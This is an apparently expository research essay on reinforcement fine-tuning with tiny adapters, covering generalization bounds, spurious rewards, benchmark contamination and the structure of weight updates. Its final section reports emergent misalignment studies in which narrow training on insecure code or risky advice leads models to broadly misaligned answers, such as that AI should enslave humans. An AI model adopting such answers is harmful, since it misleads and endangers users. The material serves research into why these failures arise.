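If a model's changes fit in a short description, there is less room for it to have merely memorised its training problems. Aghajanyan and colleagues used this idea to show that the gap between error on new examples and error on the training set is at most of the order of

√(d/m)

where d is the number of trained dimensions and m is the number of training examples. For RoBERTa-Large, this expression is 0.24 on MRPC and 0.05 on QQP. These are not actual error limits, because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on how precisely the program stores each parameter.

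In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang calculate a complete bound for reinforcement fine-tuning. A bound is vacuous if its guarantee is useless, such as an accuracy above −20%. In this paper, a bound is non-vacuous only if the accuracy it guarantees exceeds that of both random guessing and the model before fine-tuning.

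The reasoning starts with one adapter, fixed before anyone has seen the problems. The probability that its accuracy on m random problems exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Training, however, selects one adapter from many, and some adapter might do well on these problems by luck. To allow for this, the proof divides a small total failure probability δ among all possible adapters, and gives an adapter with a C-bit description a share of about δ × 2^(−C). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share gives

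t = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

A longer description therefore means a larger possible gap, and more problems mean a smaller one.

The full formula also allows for the randomness of the model's answers and for measuring accuracy on only some of the problems. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m] − √[ln(3/δ) / 2m₀]

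Here n is the number of answers sampled for each problem, and m₀ is the number of problems in the measurement. The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. Zhu and colleagues used 64 answers to each of 4,096 problems and set δ to 0.05.

To make C small without losing much accuracy, they trained Qwen3.5-4B in stages. A teacher with a rank-64 LoRA adapter first learned from outcome rewards. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation. The student had 16 multipliers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 parameters. Finally, they rounded every multiplier to one of five values and compressed the list, giving shorter codes to more common values.

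The compressed adapter for mathematics took up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The programming adapter was less than half that size, because over 80% of its multipliers rounded to a single value near zero. Putting the compressed sizes into the formula gives the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy in each domain:

| Domain | Problems in the dataset | Compressed adapter | Calculated gap |
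|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These values agree with the paper's range of 6 to 11 points. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. For database queries, the checking program accepted answers only inside the required tags, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

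The adapters also compress further than the bits argument requires. Each teacher trained for 200 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 102,400 answers. Right-or-wrong rewards could therefore supply up to 102,400 bits, 13 times the size of the compressed mathematics adapter. If that adapter had needed one bit for every reward, the gap in the guarantee would have been about 34 points instead of 11.

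An ordinary test on fresh problems would give a tighter guarantee than the compression bound. The two training stages used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics problems, so plenty remained for a separate test. With 4,096 unused problems, the margin for sampling error would be about 2 points at the same confidence level, because no one would have used those problems to select the adapter. Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle when they test their models on other domains, where the term for the adapter's size disappears. The compression bound is more valuable as an explanation, because it shows that a change small enough to describe in a kilobyte leaves little room for memorising hundreds of thousands of problems. Like an ordinary test, it covers only new problems of the same kind.

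The result depended on distillation. On mathematics, distillation gave the tiny adapter training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did over the same number of steps. Without it, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. The adapter had the same number of parameters either way, so the weaker result from direct training doesn't mean it was too small to hold a better solution. However, the comparison doesn't count the teacher's own training, which had already used a much larger adapter to search for good answers.

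During distillation, the student received a score for every token of 102,400 answers, each up to 4,096 tokens long, yet the compressed result fitted in less than a kilobyte.

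## Why does so thin a signal improve a model so quickly?

A change that fits in less than a kilobyte would make sense if the model had very little left to learn. That would also help to explain why reinforcement fine-tuning often improves a model greatly within a hundred steps, even though it supplies far less information per unit of computation than pretraining does.

### Information per unit of computation

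In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less information a model receives per token in reinforcement fine-tuning than in pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token of its training text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits once the model predicts most text well. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model receives a single score after a very long answer. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and a later version about 23,000, so a right-or-wrong score supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agentic task takes about a million generated tokens, which gives less than one bit per million.

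On these figures, a pretraining token supplies at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of long reasoning, and 3 million times as much as a token of agentic work. Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per pretraining token by dividing the storage in GPT-4's weights, counted at about 30 bits per parameter, by the number of tokens in its training data. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the weights could hold only 0.2 bits per token, but the two ratios would still be about 2,000 and 200,000.

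Answer length is only half of the calculation:

bits per unit of compute = episodes per unit of compute × bits per episode

The second factor depends on the pass rate. Suppose the answer is a single token, so that length plays no part. If the model gets it right once in 100,000 attempts, the correct token carries 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong reward carries 0.00018 bits on average. At a pass rate of 10%, the figures are 3.3 and 0.47 bits. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would then take four roughly equal stages of computation, and during the first three a reward carries at most 0.08 bits on average. Rewards become informative only near the end, so something else has to raise the pass rate to that point.

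A reward for a guess can never carry more information than the answer itself, although the comparison seems to favour rewards at pass rates above 50%. At a pass rate of 90%, the correct token carries 0.15 bits and a reward carries 0.47, but the first number is the surprise in one outcome and the second is an average. If the model assigns a probability of 90% to one answer and 10% to another, and those are the true odds, the correct token also carries 0.47 bits on average.

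Ord adds that these are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that much of what pretraining teaches is of little value. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the tasks that developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. His example is DeepMind's Go program, which was far better than any human at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe.

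Models nonetheless improve quickly. In one run described below, a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 36% to 64% on MATH-500 in 20 steps. But each step used 1,024 sampled answers, so this improvement took about 20,000 answers.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

Part of the explanation is probably that a reward bears directly on success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text do not. But relevance alone is not enough for fast learning. Programs that learned Atari games from random weights also received rewards that bore directly on the task, and they needed enormous amounts of play. The language model starts with pretrained weights, so it can improve much more from a few relevant bits.

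A second piece of evidence offered for this reply is that supervised training on a model's own correct answers does worse than a policy gradient. If so, the supervised loss, which treats every token as a target, might be drowning the signal. The mathematics does not support that explanation when the answers are fresh. For a problem with pass rate p,

average of ∇log π(o) over correct answers = ∇p / p

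The right-hand side points in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, which is also the average direction of the policy gradient. The two methods differ only in how much weight they give each problem. A habit unrelated to success is equally common in correct and incorrect answers, so its updates cancel on average.

The methods do differ in noise. For a habit that appears in half of the answers and has no effect on correctness, training on correct answers only gives updates whose variance is proportional to the pass rate p. With advantages, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), because the wrong answers push the other way. Subtracting the baseline therefore cuts the variance by 90% at a pass rate of 90%, but by only 10% at a pass rate of 10%. Reusing old answers is another likely problem. Once the weights have moved, the saved text no longer matches what the model would write,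 and repeated passes teach the model that text's incidental phrasing.

Experimental results are also mixed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successes, is sometimes surprisingly competitive. When it does worse, noise and stale text explain the gap better than the number of bits in the loss.

### Training on one problem

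If a model needs only a small push, a few problems should be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on copies of a single problem, sampling 1,024 answers at each step. The best problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

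Another problem that worked almost as well asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.699, but the answer key has 12.8. In 128 attempts before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% and 12.8 in 6.3%.

Those figures give a much tighter count of the bits. An observer who starts with the model's own probabilities needs log₂(1/0.063), or about 4 bits, to learn that the key is 12.8. After the first success, the observer can predict every later reward by reading the answer. The longest run on this problem sampled about 1.9 million answers, but their rewards together supplied only about 4 bits of information on what the checking program accepts. That is too little to contain a method for solving the hundreds of other problems the model learned to answer.

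The researchers then changed the answer key and switched off parts of the training rule. One of those parts, the entropy term, encourages more varied token choices and uses no reward.

| Training on the wind problem | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Every term switched off | 39.8% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for 929725, which the model never produced | 64.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
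| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |

Every row reports the best score during the run, which probably explains why the first row is above 36.0%. The entropy term alone achieved most of the improvement. The policy gradient without the entropy term reached 71.8%, so either one can bring out much of the same ability. A correct or nearly correct key adds about 10 points to the entropy term's result, and a plausible wrong key hurts performance.

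When the model was trained on the wind problem, its test scores kept improving after it had learned to answer that problem correctly almost every time. Much later in training, its reasoning on the problem turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. Training on a single geometry problem also raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 30.2% to 33.4%. That is mild evidence against the expectation that gains would be narrow, although better formatting could explain a three-point rise.

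Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 when trained on the wind problem alone, and to 43.2% when trained on all 1,209 problems. One problem was enough to match the full set here mainly because the full set added only 2.4 points.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the answer key altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with different rewards:

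| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 points |
| it matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| it contains a boxed expression | 13.8 points |

The coin tosses contain no information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the rewards are independent of the answers and the history, replacing the answer key with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Information about the right answers therefore cannot explain a gain of 21.4 points from such rewards.

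Much of the improvement comes from a way of answering that the model already used. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, whose output it had to predict because it couldn't execute programs. Shao and colleagues found that these answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. To test whether code caused the improvement, they made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This alone raised its score by 15 points, to 64.4%, although choosing between two styles takes at most one bit of information. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

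*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Training with random rewards gave a gain only 2 points larger.

It is less clear why random rewards should favour the better habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel within the permitted range. Below the range, clipping blocks further downward pushes and leaves the upward ones, and above the range it does the reverse. With a typical limit of 20%, clipping would block upward pushes on a token that starts at 85% only once its probability exceeded 102%, which is impossible. Tokens that are already very likely therefore get a net push upward. When the researchers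 disabled clipping, their main runs did not reproduce the improvement within 650 steps, though performance in runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account and reports experiments on data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards, regards the question as open. It summarises the 2025 paper as arguing that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that the strength of the model matters instead, since gains also appear on models outside the Qwen family. According to Mao and colleagues, the 2025 paper's reasoning is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce by chance.

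Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model directly, using OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released its weights at many points in training. They compared two of these checkpoints only 5 billion tokens apart, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from just inside "mid-training", a later stage with more task-focused text. Both learned from the same saved answers with the same random rewards, using adapters with the same starting values. When the answers had been generated by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on new arithmetic problems and the later one gained 13.7, averaged over 16 runs. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must have come from the weights.

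Gains from random rewards are erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Picking the best of eight such runs also uses the answer key, and that choice reintroduces up to 3 bits of information. Correct rewards were far more reliable. At the end of pretraining, they raised the checkpoint's score by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Neither kind helped a very early checkpoint.

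### Test problems the model had already seen

Part of what training brings out in Qwen may be memory of the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

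They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers ruined the model. Because the model almost never matched every decimal place, the correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how close the answer was, so each reward could carry more than one bit.

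Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from false rewards. This explanation fits the MATH-500 results well, and Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 also support it. Those problems were written after the models' training data ended, and the weaker rewards changed scores on them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But contamination cannot explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems. Mid-training may have given that model practice on similar problems without including the exact ones.

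Contamination also affects how to interpret the adapter experiments. An adapter that helps a model recall a stored solution needs very little capacity, because the solution is already in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues' harder tests included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21% of the MATH-500 problems and 13% of the AIME 2024 problems.

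### Is it only format or length?

Some of the reported improvement may not require any change in the weights. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including the studies of one-problem training and false rewards, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under a proper test. Wu and colleagues found a specific cause, which is that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template. Much of the apparent learning on MATH-500 only brings the model back to its score without the template.

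The evidence is weaker for Morris and colleagues' suggestion that a tiny adapter mostly teaches the model to write longer answers. In their runs, models with larger adapters tended to write longer answers and earn higher rewards. But when Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems, accuracy doubled even though answers became shorter and words such as "recheck" became slightly rarer. In the one-problem runs, those words became more common only after about 1,250 steps, long after most of the improvement. Length may matter for some models and tests, but it does not explain all of these improvements.

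### Evidence that training adds abilities

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at something it could already reach, and creates one if the model could not reach it before. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If the untrained model catches up with the trained one when both have many attempts, training has probably just made rare successes common.

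*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but often lost that advantage with many. Qu also describes two lines of work that offer contrary evidence. Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate functions, such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining and improved success with many attempts as well as with one. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model favour answers it already gave. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, as evidence of behaviour that extensive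 sampling did not find in the base model.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic runs also offer some support, since correct rewards took Qwen past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. But 16 attempts can miss solutions the untrained model could already produce, since one with a pass rate of 1% would appear in only 15% of such sets.

The two sides may be describing different starting points. Qu distinguishes whether a model ever produces a complete solution from whether it can do each step when someone sets the step up for it. If it can do both, training amplifies an ability it already has. If it can do the steps but never puts them together, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints performed every step reliably and still did not improve, because no complete solution appeared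 during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps produced the first successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that success depends on how much probability the base model already gives to the desired behaviour.

This agrees with the calculation of bits per unit of compute, but it also means that whether a solution counts as "new" depends on how many answers a run samples. If a solution appears once in 100,000 attempts, a run that samples 16 answers per problem would almost certainly miss it, while one that samples a million would almost certainly find it. No finite number of failed attempts can show that a solution's probability is zero.

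### What each view predicts for adapter size

If training only elicits abilities, an adapter needs to store little more than a preference for some of the model's existing behaviors. The adapter size needed should then depend on the model and hardly at all on the length of the run, so a tiny adapter that matches larger ones after 100 steps should still match them after 10,000. It should also capture most of the gain from random rewards, because the same behaviors produce that gain.

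If training adds abilities, the adapter has to store each thing the model learns. Small adapters should keep up at first and then fall behind, as they do in supervised training, and they should fall behind sooner on tasks the base model cannot do.

The results so far fit the first view better, but they come mostly from favourable cases. Training thirteen parameters worked well for Qwen models on mathematics, where pretraining had contributed the most. The smallest adapters barely improved the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, although full fine-tuning can improve that model greatly.

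However, a new ability doesn't necessarily need a large adapter. A model that can already compute f and g may need only a short rule for applying one after the other, even if it has never done so before. Storing unrelated solutions takes more room. Turning an answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts into its usual answer takes about 17 bits. Doing this separately for 10,000 problems would take about 170,000 bits, or 85,000 parameters at 2 bits each. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 30 times that many. The 13-parameter adapter holds at most 208 bits, enough for about 12 such answers, so any broad improvement it makes has to come from a change that helps with many problems at once.

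Evidence of new abilities would therefore suggest that rank-1 adapters are too small only if those abilities were numerous and had little in common. Researchers could test this by extending Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training adapters of several sizes on a growing number of unrelated combinations of functions. They would first need to sample the base model many times to check that it produces none of these combinations. The smallest adequate adapter should stay about the same size if one general rule for combining functions is enough, but grow with the number of combinations if the model has to learn each one separately.

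## Why can a small change in weights change behaviour so much?

"Small" can mean four different things when it describes a change to a model's weights, and a change that is small in one sense can be large in the others. These examples are for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights:

| What is small | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | How many numbers training can set | One multiplier on a fixed random grid: a single parameter that changes every weight, usually at full rank |
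| Weights altered | The share of weights with a new value | New values on the diagonal only: 0.02% of the weights change, but the rank can be full |
| Rank | How many independent input and output patterns the change contains | A rank-1 adapter: one pair of patterns, but every weight can change by any amount |
| Distance | The square root of the sum of squared changes, usually as a share of the same quantity for the original weights | Faint random noise: a tiny distance, but every weight changes and the rank is full |

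The 13-parameter adapter is small in its number of parameters, but it can alter nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, and by any distance. The bits argument is also about the number of parameters, so it doesn't directly explain why moving the weights a short distance should have a large effect.

### A short move with a large effect

Consider a model that answers yes or no by adding up 10,000 weights and converting the total s into a probability of yes, 1/(1 + e^−s). Each weight is about 1 in size, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancel, leaving a total of −5. Training then adds 0.001 to every weight:

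Before: s = −5, so the probability of yes is 0.7%

After: s = −5 + 10,000 × 0.001 = +5, so the probability of yes is 99.3%

The weights moved a distance of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a thousandth of their original length of 100, and the model now gives the opposite answer. Such a small move had a large effect because of its direction. If the 10,000 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, s would typically move by only 0.1, and the probability of yes would stay near 0.7%.

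Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this contrast in real models. The usual measure of how far a model's outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over what the new model would write. For a short move in the weights, the KL divergence at one token is approximately

KL ≈ ½ × Var(Δz)

where Δz lists the changes in the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities, and the variance weights each token by its probability. Doubling the move doubles every Δz and so quadruples the divergence. Shiromani divided the divergence that a training update causes by the average for random moves of the same length, and called the ratio leverage. In the yes-or-no example it would be about 10,000.

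These are the results for published models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

| Training stage | Distance moved, as a share of the weights' length | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37% to 38% | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning of a base model | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |

The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random change to the weights would have to be 20 to 39 times as large as the reinforcement update to change the outputs as much.

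Much of the difference in the table comes from how far the weights moved, rather than from rewards finding unusually effective directions. In Shiromani's controlled runs, supervised fine-tuning began with high leverage and lost it as the weights moved further. The published reinforcement runs stopped at short distances, and their leverage was only 1.2 to 4.5 times that of a supervised run on Qwen2.5-7B at the same distances. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that early supervised training is also highly effective.

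### How many weights change?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but reinforcement fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed by more than 0.00001. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the new models did as well as the originals or better.

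Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate of one millionth, Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by about that much per step, so the stored value would change only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

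Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in the 16-bit copy that generates the answers change at each step. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The model performed just as well, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

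*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) agrees that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but argues that it cannot be the whole cause. Using a measure suited to bf16, the paper reports that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement fine-tuning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. But five runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with different data and training rules, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

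Zhu and colleagues attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which they say steers updates away from the directions that each matrix amplifies most. Rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because a small weight needs a smaller update than a large one to reach the next bf16 value, and the same weights were small at the start of all five runs.

How many weights count as changed therefore depends on the threshold. Nearly all of them change slightly in 32-bit numbers, and perhaps a third change in bf16. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that measure, 0.00% of the weights in a 14-billion-weight model had changed after 200 steps of full fine-tuning.

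Sparsity also doesn't depend on how many bits the training signal contains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, with a label of at most one bit marking the better one. Yet they found that DPO left only 7% to 8% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike what the model would write. Training on text close to the model's own produces small updates, and rounding then hides many of them.

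### How can an update be full-rank and nearly rank-1?

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank. This seems to conflict with *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, which found that the strongest rank-1 part of each update recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance.

An update can be sparse and still have full rank, as the diagonal example shows, so sparsity doesn't resolve the conflict. *GeoRA* (2026) confirms that random noise has almost the same spread of singular values whether it fills a matrix or only a few scattered entries.

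The two findings are compatible because rank counts every direction, however weak. Suppose an update has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 999 equal to 1. Its rank is 1,000. Its squared length is the sum of the squared singular values, 100 + 999 = 1,099. The top direction is ten times as strong as any other, but it accounts for only 9% of the squared length.

Real updates have a similar shape. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found one large singular value followed by a long tail that contained almost all of the update's squared length. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two reinforcement fine-tuned versions of a coding model and found that the ten largest singular values in each layer explained only 10% to 19% of the difference between their weights.

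The 99% result also depends on a rescaling step. Ye and colleagues stretched the top direction until it was as long as the whole update, which in the example above means multiplying it by 3.3. They say it would otherwise be too weak to have much effect. The test therefore shows that moving far enough in one direction can produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out that the other directions contributed during training. Some of the other strong directions also improved reasoning considerably when tested alone.

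A second experiment by Ye and colleagues is more informative because they restricted the update during training. Every ten steps, they kept only the top direction of the weight change so far, then continued training. Accuracy on new problems stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although training rewards were lower. This agrees with the success of rank-1 adapters.

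The rest of the update may still matter for other abilities. When Ye and colleagues kept only the stretched top direction of the update in five finished models, four lost about 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They conclude that the weaker directions help preserve such knowledge. But stretching also moves the model further in the top direction than training did, which alone could cause the loss.

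*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation produced weight updates 10 to 100 times as long as those from reinforcement learning, and that recovering the gains from these methods took many more directions. This fits the idea that richer signals teach more. But the difference could also come from training for longer or on less familiar text, since the comparison didn't hold the data or how far the weights moved fixed.

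The size of a weight change doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the squared change was spread almost evenly over 62 of the model's 64 layers. But swapping groups of layers between the two versions of the model showed that the first and last quarters had almost no effect on behaviour, while eight layers in the middle accounted for about half of the difference.

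### Large gains from small changes in output

A model's test score can also rise a great deal while its output probabilities change only slightly. Suppose it solves a problem in 25% of attempts. The smallest change that makes it always succeed is to remove the wrong answers and keep the relative probabilities of the right ones. Each right answer becomes four times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original model is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In general, it is

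log₂(1/p)

for a pass rate of p. This is the divergence for a whole answer. Spread over 800 tokens, 2 bits is only 0.0025 bits per token, so most of the tokens could keep almost the same probabilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other perfect solution is closer to the original model in this sense, and that a policy gradient converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent. The proof assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks, so they also tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement fine-tuning changed the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

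To study what causes forgetting, one experiment trained a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions. The KL divergence between the original and new networks on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an earlier task. That figure comes from averaging over the original network's probabilities; averaging over the new network's explained 93%. Different measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58%.

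Forgetting was low when the training data was close to what the model already produced, even without a scalar reward. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. In a language-model test, training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

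### Broad changes from a supervised rank-1 adapter

The low information content of rewards does not seem to be the general reason why small adapters can change behaviour. If it were, supervised training should need a much larger adapter to have a comparable effect, and research on emergent misalignment provides a strong counterexample. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model becomes harmful in many situations after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

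Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning on answers that contained insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. On a broader set of 48 questions, the trained model's rate was only 6%. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

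Turner and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) reproduced this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on examples of risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply with both the rank-1 adapter and a much larger rank-32 adapter on all the matrices.

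An adapter like this has fewer than 20,000 parameters, whichever matrix it modifies, so at 2 bits each it could hold at most 40,000 bits. The dataset had 6,000 answers. If they averaged 50 tokens at 1 bit per token, they contained 300,000 bits, over seven times what the adapter could store. The adapter couldn't have memorised all the advice, but it could learn a general tendency shared by the examples.

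Even training with a scalar reward can cause broad misalignment too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when they used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers in one field, such as health or car maintenance. Since a reward carries so little information, the researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

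Both signals produce the effect, so a scalar reward cannot be the general explanation. Something about the pretrained model must make the broad change easy to reach.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activations gave a few directions that represent what kind of person is speaking. These directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, which could explain how training on one subject changes behaviour on the others.

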